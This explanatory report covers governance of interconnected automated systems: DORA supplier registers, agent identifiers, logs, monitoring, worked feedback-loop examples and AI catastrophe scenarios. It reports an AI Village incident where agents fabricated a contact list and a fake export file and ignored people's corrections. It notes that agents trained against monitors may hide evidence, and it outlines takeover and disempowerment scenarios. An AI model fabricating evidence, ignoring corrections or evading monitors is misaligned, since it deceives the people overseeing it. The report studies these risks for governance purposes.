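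The authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, four weeks after Amazon's outage in Northern Virginia. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that it also covers data centre operators, network providers and sellers of specialist financial technology.

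One of the three authorities oversees each critical supplier and can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, for example about contract terms that create a single point of failure. This oversight has barely begun. In May, PwC Legal (2026) described draft oversight plans for the year and newly formed examination teams. In July, PwC Legal (2026) reported that no supplier on the list had yet faced enforcement action.

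### How good the data is

In 2024 the authorities held a trial run, and almost 1,000 firms volunteered their registers. According to their summary that December, the authorities ran 116 checks on each register. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed every check, and half of the rest failed fewer than five.

Only 6.5 per cent of registers in the trial passed all 116 checks, which makes the data sound worse than it was. If every register had a 97.7 per cent chance of passing each check, about 6.5 per cent would pass them all, and the average register would fail fewer than three. But about 86 per cent of the registers that failed any checks would then have failed fewer than five. In the trial only half did, so a sizeable group must have been much worse than the rest. Automatic checks also mostly test form, such as whether a code is valid and whether the tables agree with each other, so a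 register that leaves out a supplier can pass.

The first compulsory collection followed in early 2025. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper from a trade body for banks, describes it as a heavy burden. AFME has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaints are specific. Supervisors wanted files in different formats, so firms had to convert the same register several times. Many common errors came from small technical details, such as capital letters. Some supervisors rejected a file before checking all of it, so a firm could correct one set of errors and then learn of another.

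AFME's most important complaint for tracing connections is about the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company. The register requires one for most suppliers outside the EU, but those suppliers often don't have to get one. Without a shared code, a computer that combines registers may count a supplier whose name is spelled two ways as two suppliers, and so understate the sector's dependence on it.

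The 2026 collection had some of the same problems. Procedures for submitting registers still differed between countries in March, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* (2026), and in July PwC Legal listed data quality among the authorities' priorities. The authorities do not seem to have published a pass rate for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data has improved since the trial.

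Errors interfere more with tracing chains of suppliers than with finding dominant suppliers. If a fifth of all entries were missing at random, a supplier that 500 firms use would still appear in about 400 registers, but a chain of three entries would be complete only about half the time.

### Looking for a loop in five rows

The table is an invented example of what even a perfect register would contain. It combines columns from several of the official tables. Ashbank is a bank, Birch is a fund manager, and the other three companies sell technology.

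| Row | Firm | Function | Type of service | Supplier | Rank | Who receives the supplier's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashbank | Share trading | Price data | Pricewell | 1 | Ashbank |
| 2 | Ashbank | Share trading | Price data | Cumulo | 2 | Pricewell |
| 3 | Birch | Fund management | Risk scores | Riskline | 1 | Birch |
| 4 | Birch | Fund management | Risk scores | Cumulo | 2 | Riskline |
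| 5 | Birch | Fund management | Cloud servers | Cumulo | 1 | Birch |

The first two rows come from Ashbank's register and the other three from Birch's. Together, the registers show that both firms depend on Cumulo, although Ashbank has no contract with it. This dependence is clear from the supplier, rank and recipient columns alone, and the function column shows which parts of each business would stop if Cumulo failed.

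The type of service listed for a supplier may not be what that supplier provides. Every row in a chain must give the type of service the firm itself buys, so row 2 lists Cumulo under "price data" even though it rents servers to Pricewell.

To look for a loop, we can treat each row as an arrow from a supplier to its customer. The arrows run from Cumulo to Pricewell to Ashbank, from Cumulo to Riskline to Birch, and from Cumulo directly to Birch. Every path ends at Ashbank or Birch, so a computer search would find no loop.

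But suppose Ashbank's trading program sells shares when Pricewell reports a lower price. Birch's program sells the same shares when Riskline's risk score rises, and the score rises when the price falls. Each sale then pushes the price down further, Pricewell reports the lower price, Riskline's score rises, and both programs sell again. This creates two feedback loops through the share price. The register shows neither, because a firm has no supply contract for the effect of its sales on the market. Similarly, the two booksellers in the 2011 price spiral had no contract with each other.

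Suppose that for each 1 per cent fall in the price, Ashbank's sales lower it by a further 0.5 per cent and Birch's by a further 0.4 per cent. Both firms react to the same price, so their effects add up to a combined gain of 0.9, and an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to about 10 per cent. With only Ashbank in the market, it would grow to 2 per cent. If Birch then adjusts its program so that its sales lower the price by 0.6 per cent instead of 0.4, the combined gain is 1.1 and each further fall is larger than the one before. Each firm's own loop still has a gain well below 1, and all five rows of the register are unchanged.

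### The missing columns

To find this loop, a supervisor would also need to know what signal passes along each link, how fast it travels, and how the receiver reacts. Some of the existing columns record related but different information.

The reliance column records what happens to a function if a service stops. It doesn't cover how the function reacts to a wrong or falling value, which is a different matter, as the lockout at Amazon's support site showed. The recovery column records how long the firm allows itself to restore a function, in whole hours, with 1 entered for anything under an hour. These units would be too coarse for recording the speed of firms' links, since the whole 2010 flash crash took less than an hour.

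The location column has a similar limit. It gives the country from which a supplier provides a service, so firms that depended on Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia would have the same entry as firms that used those in Oregon.

Firms may add information to their registers in any format, so they could record signals, speeds and reactions. But they have little reason to, and the results would be hard to combine if each firm chose its own format. A compulsory column for reactions would also be hard to fill in. Ashbank would have to describe its trading strategy, which is among its most valuable secrets, and it might react to a price fall quite differently on a quiet day than in a panic. It would be more practical for supervisors to ask how much a program can sell in a minute and what stops it automatically, since a firm can answer both without revealing its strategy or predicting its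 behaviour in a crisis.

The combined registers could reveal circular supply, which is one kind of loop. One firm's register might show that Pricewell runs on Cumulo's servers, while another's shows that Cumulo buys a service from Pricewell. If both companies stopped at once, each might need the other before it could restart. No single firm would see both halves, but the three authorities receive all the registers and could search them for such circles. They did not have to do so to choose the 19 critical suppliers. The registers would show only that a circle exists, so somebody would have to ask the two companies how strongly each depends on the other.

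The register is useful for finding concentration and chains among suppliers, and this information is most of what a supervisor needs in a cascade. When a large supplier fails, supervisors can use the register to find out within minutes which firms to call. The register is poorly suited to measuring loop gain.

### Software components and high-risk AI systems

A software bill of materials is narrower than the register and lists the components inside one software product. The US government set its minimum contents in 2021. They include each component's supplier, name and version, and how the components depend on one another. US federal agencies may ask for one when they buy software. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw one up for most products with digital elements, but not to publish it.

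A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, is most useful after somebody finds a flaw. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious one in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, and many companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. EU law requires manufacturers to list at least the top level of components, but Log4j was often several levels down, so a list that met only this minimum could miss it. A bill of materials also doesn't show what a product is connected to. Two copies of the same pricing program have the same list whether they run in separate shops or undercut each other on one website.

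The EU's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Providers must register these systems before putting them on the market, and most entries will be public. Each entry gives the provider, the system's purpose, and a short description of the information it uses and how it works. These details come closer to recording a signal than anything in the financial registers, but the entry doesn't list the other systems that use the output, so undeclared consumers would not appear. A retailer's pricing program or a drinks maker's label reader wouldn't be in the database because neither counts as high-risk. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database is unlikely to be close to complete before then. The designers of proposed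 registries for AI agents would face the same choice about what to record.

### Cost, stale entries and a map for attackers

Financial firms mainly object to the work the register requires. AFME consistently heard from its members that it was among the hardest parts of DORA to carry out, because it has many data fields that serve several purposes. The authorities mainly answer that the requirements are proportionate. Firms have to supply additional information, such as risk assessments and supply chains, only for services that support critical or important functions, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024). The European Commission also allows a group of companies to keep one register for all its members.

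Proportionality is reasonable if the danger is that an important supplier fails. It works less well for loops, because a loop can run through a connection that everyone considers minor, such as the drinks maker's holiday label. DORA's register holds the least detail on the links that firms judge unimportant. Collecting full detail on all of them would be expensive, though, and most would turn out harmless.

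Another objection is that entries go out of date. The rules require firms to review their registers regularly, correct errors promptly and tell supervisors in good time about planned contracts for critical functions. The EU authorities' copy is older. From 2026 it describes the position on 31 December and arrives by 31 March, so the information is 15 months old when the next copy replaces it. If firms change 2 per cent of their entries each month, about a quarter of the copy is wrong by then. This matters little for a supplier that hundreds of firms use, but the three entries in a chain would have only about a 40 per cent chance of all being up to date.

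The last objection is that a combined register would help attackers choose the most damaging target, because it shows which suppliers many firms share, which would be hardest to replace and which firms have no plan for leaving a supplier. The authorities' reporting decision sets rules on confidentiality and access, according to RegAlert, and the public list contains only the names of the critical suppliers. These measures limit who can read the data but can't rule out theft. The register has no columns for network addresses or passwords, so a stolen copy would be more help in choosing a victim than in breaking in. The European authorities can't drop suppliers' names, as the SEC dropped customers' names from its audit trail, because without them the register could not show who depends on whom.

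## Proposals to identify, log and govern AI agents across organisations

Europe's register of technology suppliers is based on contracts, but an AI agent can deal with an unknown party's agent without a contract between their owners. In August 2026 the Australian government released *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report on what an organisation can still control in that situation. The report draws mainly on published research and makes no policy recommendations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with funding from the government's industry department.

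### Three tiers and four practices

Reid and colleagues sorted systems of agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when a company uses several to sort and resolve its staff's IT support requests. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no authority over all of them, although some owners may follow the same voluntary standards.

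An organisation can change tiers without noticing. It may build and test a customer service agent for use by people. If a customer then sends their own agent, the two agents form a system that nobody has tested and no single organisation governs. Similarly, Maier warned in 1998 that people misjudge how much control they have over a system of systems.

The report examines four practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution means working out which agents caused an outcome and on whose authority they acted. Authorisation means making sure an agent acts with its owner's permission. Oversight means that people can follow what the agents do and step in. Evaluation means checking that the system is fit for its purpose before and during use. The table gives an example of what each practice can rely on in each tier.

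| Practice | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It logs every step under its own agent identities | Each participant signs its records, and a shared identity system joins them | Nobody can issue identities to every agent |
| Authorisation | It checks permission before each important action | A cooling-off period gives owners time to cancel a deal | Nobody can force agents that copy themselves to stop |
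| Oversight | Its reviewers can pause agents or undo their work | Participants pool data to find patterns that none of them can see alone | Nobody has the job of keeping agents' messages readable |
| Evaluation | It tests all its agents together | Participants test their agents in a shared environment | Owners test against simulated strangers, and the results soon go out of date |

Reid and colleagues' main claim is that controls move out of each organisation's reach from one tier to the next. In one of their invented examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to pay more than $10,000. A manager could cancel the order if the seller were another department, but the seller is another company, so the buyer has to use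 the marketplace's dispute process.

Attribution can fail even inside one organisation. The records may be incomplete, or complete but too complex for anyone to find the decisive step. In other cases there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. This is usually true of runaway loops. Better records would show that the loop ran, but they could not identify one link as the cause, since removing any link would have ended the loop.

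Feedback loops can also form among a single operator's own agents. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several AI companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each spent more than eight hours on the search before somebody ended it.

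The invented list led to a file, which strengthened the belief in the list. Reid and colleagues suggested tagging each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that this one was empty and unsourced. They didn't regard any single measure as a complete fix. For example, they often recommend mixing models from different companies so that agents don't all make the same mistakes, but the Village already had such a mixture.

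### How common connected agents are

Reid and colleagues also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and companies that sell agents. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. When one agent passed work to another, there was usually a single handoff, in which the next agent received the whole original request and only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were an exception, since they start helper agents to work on parts of a task. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions.

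The report thanks ten people for these consultations, so the finding is an informed impression, not a survey result. It also gives no figure for how many organisations could list their own agents. The same passage notes that assistants working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars or code. An organisation that lists only the connections it designed would miss these interactions.

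Automated links between companies are further off, but in some cases one side is already automated. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, while the suppliers still use human negotiators. If suppliers start using agents too, the two sides will form a feedback loop without either company having to change its own software.

### When many agents follow the same price

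For the second tier, Reid and colleagues describe loops under the heading "destabilising dynamics". Their example is a market such as energy retail, where a few sellers offer similar services and many customers use agents to find the best price. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price because of the surge, the agents all move to whichever rival is now cheapest, and that rival raises its price too. The agents can move together without communicating because they all read the same prices.

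One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. This would help with a reinforcing loop, but the switching example is closer to a balancing loop, because the higher price reduces demand. A delay can make a balancing loop overshoot, as it did with the pool of servers. If 10,000 agents react to a price cut and each has to wait exactly a day, they still all arrive together, reacting to a price that is a day old. Random delays spread over 24 hours would probably work better, because the agents would arrive at about 417 an hour and the seller could adjust its price after the first few hundred.

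They also suggest circuit breakers that slow or pause trading when too many agents act alike. For breakers that protect a shared resource, they want the operator to keep the trigger secret so that it's harder for agents to exploit. Stock exchanges publish their triggers, which lets firms plan for a halt. A secret trigger is harder for honest companies to prepare for, and outsiders can't check whether the operator chose it sensibly.

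### Identifiers and the people behind them

A platform can't pause the right agents or reach their owners unless it knows whose agents they are. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out who uses agents, and where, why and how: identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a watermark in an image or a line in the header of a request to another program. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. For example, they might require it only on purchases and show it only to the bank and the seller.

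An identifier can also link to an "agent card", which might list the agent's goals, the tools it can use, its test results, its user and its deployer (the company that runs it for users). If people reported an agent for fraud, a regulator could find its card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut it down. A fuller card is more useful but more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues suggested asking for more detail when the activity is riskier.

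Simple identifiers are already in use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides of a card payment recognise that an agent made the purchase, according to Reid and colleagues.

An agent's identifier doesn't have to reveal its owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat identity binding as a separate step, in which the identity of a person or company is verified and then linked to the agent or its actions. The identifier works like a car's number plate, which everyone can see while a registry holds the driver's name. An intermediary could keep the owners' names and release them only for legal action, or just confirm that a real person is responsible.

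*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that without such a link, the victim of a harmful agent can see what it did but has no direct way to find its operator. Its examples include romance scams and attacks on websites, where the operator wants to hide. The owner of an agent stuck in a loop usually doesn't want to hide and would welcome being contacted. For honest owners, a working contact address, like the postmaster address in email, would solve much of the problem.

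Agents are harder to count than cars. The law article *How to Count AIs* points out that they can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running copies based on more than one model. Reid and colleagues therefore want a separate identifier for each running copy. Identifiers are also difficult to withdraw if no central office is in touch with everyone who might check them. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

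### Registries and who would issue identities

The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues such credentials to agents. A company that sells agents can identify its own but has no reason to identify anyone else's, and agents that people run on their own computers have no issuer at all. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt solved by automatically issuing free certificates that let browsers verify the sites they connected to. Agents have no equivalent, and Reid and colleagues thought a government-funded standards body might be best placed to create one.

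Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, shows why the issuer matters. When it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind them, about 88 agents per person. A system that counts endorsements would be easy to fool there, because one person could register many agents and have them endorse one another. MIT's Project NANDA is building a federated registry that records signals such as an agent's accuracy and number of incidents. Reid and colleagues warned that agents could distort these signals if they are based on agents' reports about one another.

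The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, also calls for standard agent identifiers and model registries. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In August 2026 an international statement, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, still described standardising agent protocols as a key challenge.

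Even a complete registry of agents and their owners would not show how each agent reacts to what the others do. Europe's register of suppliers has the same gap.

### Logs held by each company

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs. The deployer can see all of these, while the operator of a tool the agent uses, such as a booking website, sees only the requests that reach the tool. Chan and colleagues expected the deployer's logs to be better for explaining an agent's behaviour and the tool operator's logs to be better for measuring effects on that tool. Investigators could also combine logs to study how a fault spreads from agent to agent.

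Software can record its own actions automatically, which human employees rarely do. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt considered this an advantage but warned that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The published version (2026) argues that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

Logs from different organisations aren't linked by default. Reid and colleagues call the result a "broken attribution chain" and propose repairing it with a shared identity system, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each participant on the record of its own agents' actions. The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the participant can produce but anyone can check. It commits the participant to one version of events but doesn't prove that an action happened.

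Recording agents' actions may not be enough to explain a feedback loop. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network company Cisco, imagines three agents responding to a slow database. One doubles its capacity, another sees the spare capacity and starts removing it, and a third sends more traffic through. Two minutes later the database is down, and engineers need three days to work out why, because each logged decision looks correct. Vaccaro recommends recording what an agent was looking at when it decided. Cisco sells monitoring products, but the advice is sound because agents in a loop react to each other's changes, and a log of actions alone would not show what each agent was reacting to.

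### Monitoring, privacy and central power

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can flag or block them. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools. It can also pause an agent until the user confirms an unusual action, as banks do with suspicious payments. The software can do all this without keeping a record of the agent's actions.

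Some dangers are visible only when many agents are observed together. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank's system. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed using identifiers to track which agents deal with one another and raising an alarm when their combined activity passes a threshold. Only someone who sees traffic from many owners' agents could do this, in practice a large deployer or the operator of a shared platform.

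That position also carries power. If agents handle people's shopping, travel and correspondence, a log of the agents' actions is close to a log of what those people do. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or deployers could use the logs for surveillance, and an investor's objection to the stock market's audit trail would apply to far more of people's lives.

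Chan and colleagues suggested limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, while a regulator could request identifiable records for a particular case after showing a strong need. The CFTC, for example, collects identifying details only from traders above a certain size. Another option is a data trust, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records.

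Many business customers want no logs, and some cloud companies sell that as a feature. Google's no-logging option kept records for 72 hours, according to the 2024 paper. That would cover only three rounds of a daily loop like the one that drove up the price of the fly book. A monitor that watches for a limit could still stop such a loop, so strict privacy rules hinder reconstructing a loop more than preventing one.

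People can also avoid deployers by running downloadable models on their own or rented computers. Chan and colleagues considered asking cloud providers to watch for large deployments, which use a lot of computing power. This would let another central party see customers' activity, and it would miss small deployments, even though two small agents can form a loop.

If developers train agents to score well with a monitor, the agents may learn to hide the evidence it relies on. Reid and colleagues advise keeping monitors' scores out of training.

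### What agent protocols carry

Logs are easier to join if the messages contain information that links them. Two open protocols are the obvious places to put it. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, lets agents send each other messages and tasks.

The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide identifiers, but mostly for use within a single connection or conversation. The Model Context Protocol numbers each request so that a program can match it to the reply. Agent2Agent identifies each message and can group related messages under a shared label. Its guidance also recommends a web standard for passing a trace identifier from one service to the next, which would help engineers join their logs. Neither version sets a hop limit like the one in email. Both let programmers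 attach extra data, so two companies could agree to add their own hop count.

Agent2Agent also has no real counterpart to email's mark for automatic replies. It labels each message as coming from the "user" or the "agent", but the "user" is whichever side made the request, which may be another agent. Agents have to answer each other's automatic messages, as two programs arranging a meeting by email do, so a count of automatic exchanges since a person last approved one would be more useful than such a mark.

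A trace identifier and a count would last only as long as programs keep copying them. If an agent reads an offer on Monday and places an order on Tuesday, it will probably start a new conversation, and the order will not show that the offer prompted it. Large vendors may also adopt incompatible standards, in which case the identifier and count would be lost when one vendor's agents interact with another's.

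### A reordering agent and a discount agent

An example shows what each of these tools could contribute. Suppose a shop's agent reorders 100 cases of coffee, plus 12 cases for each percentage point of discount, since coffee keeps well. The supplier's agent gives 1 point of discount for every 10 cases above 100 in the last order. Each rule makes sense if the other side doesn't react, but together they have a gain of 12 / 10 = 1.2.

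The loop starts when the shop orders 10 extra cases one week for a holiday. The supplier's agent then offers 1 point off the next order, and the shop's agent orders 12 extra cases.

| Round | Discount (percentage points) | Cases ordered | Surplus cases bought so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 125 | 99 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 162 | 322 |
| 20 | 31.9 | 483 | 2,250 |

This takes almost three weeks if the agents trade once a day, or 20 minutes if they trade once a minute. By then the shop has a surplus worth more than 22 normal orders, and the supplier is selling at almost a third off.

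| Tool | What it would reveal | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent sent the order or offer, and possibly which company is responsible | The other company |
| Registry | That both agents exist, and who owns them | Anyone with access |
| One company's log | Every order and discount, and its own agent's reasons | That company |
| Joined logs | The reasons behind both agents' actions | Both companies, or an investigator |
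| Real-time monitor | An order or discount above a set limit | The company running the monitor |
| Platform-wide monitoring | Orders and discounts rising together across many customers | The platform's operator |

Either company could find this loop in its own log, because every order and every discount passes between the two. Eisen worked out the booksellers' rules from even less information. Joining the logs would also show each company the other's rule, which would help settle who should pay for the coffee. Joined logs would matter more if a wholesaler traded between the two companies, because the shop would see only the wholesaler's offers and could not tell that its own orders were causing them.

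Identifiers and registries would not stop the loop. The supplier wants to sell to agents, so knowing that an agent placed the order gives it no reason to refuse. The supplier would know whom to call, but that would help only after someone had noticed the problem.

Simple limits would stop the loop, and one company can impose them alone. If the shop's software held every order above 150 cases for a person to approve, it would catch the order in round nine, when the storeroom held 208 surplus cases. If the software allowed five automatic reorders after a manual one and then required a person's approval, the surplus would be 99 cases. The software would have to count the automatic reorders in its own records, because each order is a new message.

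A cap on the discount would do less. With a cap of 5 points, the orders from the shop's agent would stop growing at 160 cases, but it would still buy 60 surplus cases each time until the storeroom was full. The shop would also need a rule that takes its existing stock into account, which would add a balancing loop.

### Forty shops and one supplier

With more customers, the shops lose this control. Suppose the supplier's agent sets one discount for 40 identical shops and adds 1 point of discount for every 400 extra cases they order in total. Each shop still orders 12 more cases for each point. The gain is 40 × 12 / 400 = 1.2, as before, but each shop contributes only 0.03 of it.

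If one shop switched its agent to fixed orders of 100 cases, it would protect itself, but the gain for the rest would fall only to 1.17. Seven of the 40 shops would have to switch before the gain dropped below 1. No shop can see the others' orders, so each sees only that the discount keeps improving. The supplier can see the total orders and can end the loop by holding the discount constant.

Reid and colleagues' claim that controls move out of reach is therefore right for the shops in this example but not for the supplier, which sets the price and is best placed to limit it. In other markets, prices come from the trades of thousands of independent parties, and no participant is as well placed to limit them as the supplier is here.

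### Governing what agents share

One proposal is to govern the environment agents share as well as the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues (2025) explain this by comparison with road traffic. Training improves individual drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras influence how drivers affect one another. Developers can likewise train an agent to behave well, but not with every unfamiliar agent it may meet.

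The comparison with roads suits feedback loops, which can form even when each agent is working properly. It is weaker on ownership, because a public authority usually owns the roads, while on the open internet somebody has to persuade separate owners to adopt the equivalent of traffic lights.

Chan and colleagues considered how much each kind of infrastructure depends on wide adoption. A communication protocol is useless unless both sides use it, and an identifier helps only if others recognise it. An oversight layer, which lets a user step in before an agent acts, helps its owner even if nobody else has one. Rollbacks, which undo what an agent did, and email's limit on repeat replies have the same advantage. Owners who want protection now should start with measures like these.

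A company can't always roll back a trade with another company on its own. The shop's software can cancel an order still in its own queue, but once the coffee is on a lorry, the shop needs the supplier's consent. This is why Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods for deals between agents, so that owners can review a transaction before it becomes final. A one-day period would have let the shop cancel each order, provided somebody read the notices. If the agents traded every minute, they would generate more than 1,400 notices a day, so a person would need software to pick out the unusual ones.

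Shared testing could find some loops before deployment. Under federated governance, participants could put their agents in a test environment together and watch them for many rounds, since a single exchange between the shop and the supplier would look normal. Reid and colleagues cite a programme on agents at ARIA, a British research funding agency, as an example of this work. In its programme thesis, Obadia (2026) envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements on people's behalf. Shared tests are expensive because agents don't always respond in the same way, so researchers have to repeat each run. The tests also can't include agents that join later.

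The largest gap is the lack of a way to stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Financial circuit breakers provide a model for halting activity, software registries already withdraw faulty releases, and emergency response teams coordinate defences against cyberattacks. Reid and colleagues found that nobody had combined these for agents. They also thought it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it paused thousands of customers' agents and the customers lost money.

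A halt on one platform could make matters worse elsewhere, as in the 2010 flash crash, when each stock exchange had its own rules. Agents that find one marketplace closed may move to another within seconds. After the crash, the SEC was able to apply the same price bands to every exchange, but no regulator has similar authority over every marketplace, tool registry and identity provider that agents use.

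Reid and colleagues argue for building this shared infrastructure early, because adding it once large numbers of agents depend on existing arrangements may be too expensive or even impossible. But if organisations rarely connect agents by design, as their consultations suggest, the builders have little experience to help them choose thresholds. The trading halts of August 2015 showed that a sensible rule can work badly with the wrong settings. It is safer to begin with identifiers, contact addresses and a legal basis for emergency halts, and to set the thresholds later.

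Choosing good thresholds will require records of loops that owners caught in time. Reid and colleagues found that public incident databases mostly contain failures that had already become public, and that companies tend not to disclose the subtler ones they discover internally. A shop that stopped its reordering agent after 208 surplus cases would have little reason to report the problem, although the supplier's other customers might be about to have it too.

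## Could an unplanned loop cause a catastrophe?

None of the loops described so far did lasting harm on a large scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By comparison, the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Europe's worst in over 20 years, cut off more than 50 million people for less than a day.

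Some researchers argue that connected AI systems could do far more harm without anyone intending it. Three of their scenarios involve loops between systems that nobody controls as a whole.

### A production web, a patchwork and a gradual loss of influence

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a scenario called the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, software that recommends business decisions becomes so good that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until together they can operate without outside input. People get cheap goods, so regulators struggle to prove harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop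 them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch told this story in four versions. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another, engineers do, and in a third, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The main changes in these three versions take years. In the fourth, a "flash economy", automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150. At the start of the second year, they begin covering the Earth with factories.

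Critch's scenarios all end the same way, so he blamed competitive pressure rather than any particular company. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition acts as a balancing loop around the trend towards automation, because a company that automates more slowly loses business until it speeds up or closes.

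*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system, but the Google DeepMind researchers think it could also emerge as a "patchwork" of weaker agents that pass tasks to one another. For example, one agent might coordinate a financial report while a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. No single agent could write the report. If enough agents with different skills were connected, the network might be able to do almost any task, although no developer had built or tested it as a whole.

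A patchwork AGI would not necessarily be harmful, but it could be dangerous because developers' safety methods mostly apply to one model at a time, and people might not notice that the network had become far more capable than its parts.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. US workers, for example, have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

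The loop in this scenario runs between institutions. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs.

Critch also told a shorter story about a "flash war", which is the closest of these to a simple loop between two systems. Two countries each connect their attack-detection system to automatic, all-out retaliation, and one of the detection systems malfunctions.

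| Scenario | Pace | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Production web, main versions | Slow, over years | Competition between companies |
| Flash economy | Fast, within about two years | The same competition, with automated dealmaking |
| Flash war | Sudden | Each side's threat to retaliate |
| Patchwork AGI | Gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better way to assign tasks | Agents using one another's skills |
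| Gradual disempowerment | Slow by definition | Economic and political power that strengthen each other |

### Five premises

None of these researchers sets out the case as a list, but their scenarios share an argument that can be stated as five premises:

1. People keep adding connections between systems, and nobody owns the whole.
2. Some of the loops this creates are reinforcing and fast.
3. Nobody sees them in time.
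4. Nothing brakes them.
5. The harm is global, and nobody can undo it.

All five must hold for the same loop, which makes the argument demanding. Suppose that 1,000 fast reinforcing loops form each year. One in ten escapes notice, one in ten of those escapes every brake, and one in 1,000 of the remainder does permanent global harm. The risk of such harm is then about 1 per cent a year. But if every loop that escapes notice also escapes the brakes, perhaps because it is too fast for both, the risk is almost 10 per cent a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the risk depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently.

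The argument fits the sudden scenarios better than the slow ones. Gradual disempowerment would happen over a long time and largely in public, so the argument there has to be that people notice the loop and have time to act, but competition keeps them from acting.

### Connections without a common owner

The evidence for the first premise is good. Standard protocols have made it much easier to connect agents to tools and to each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) describes a new economic layer of agents as inevitable and suggests that it could arise without planning.

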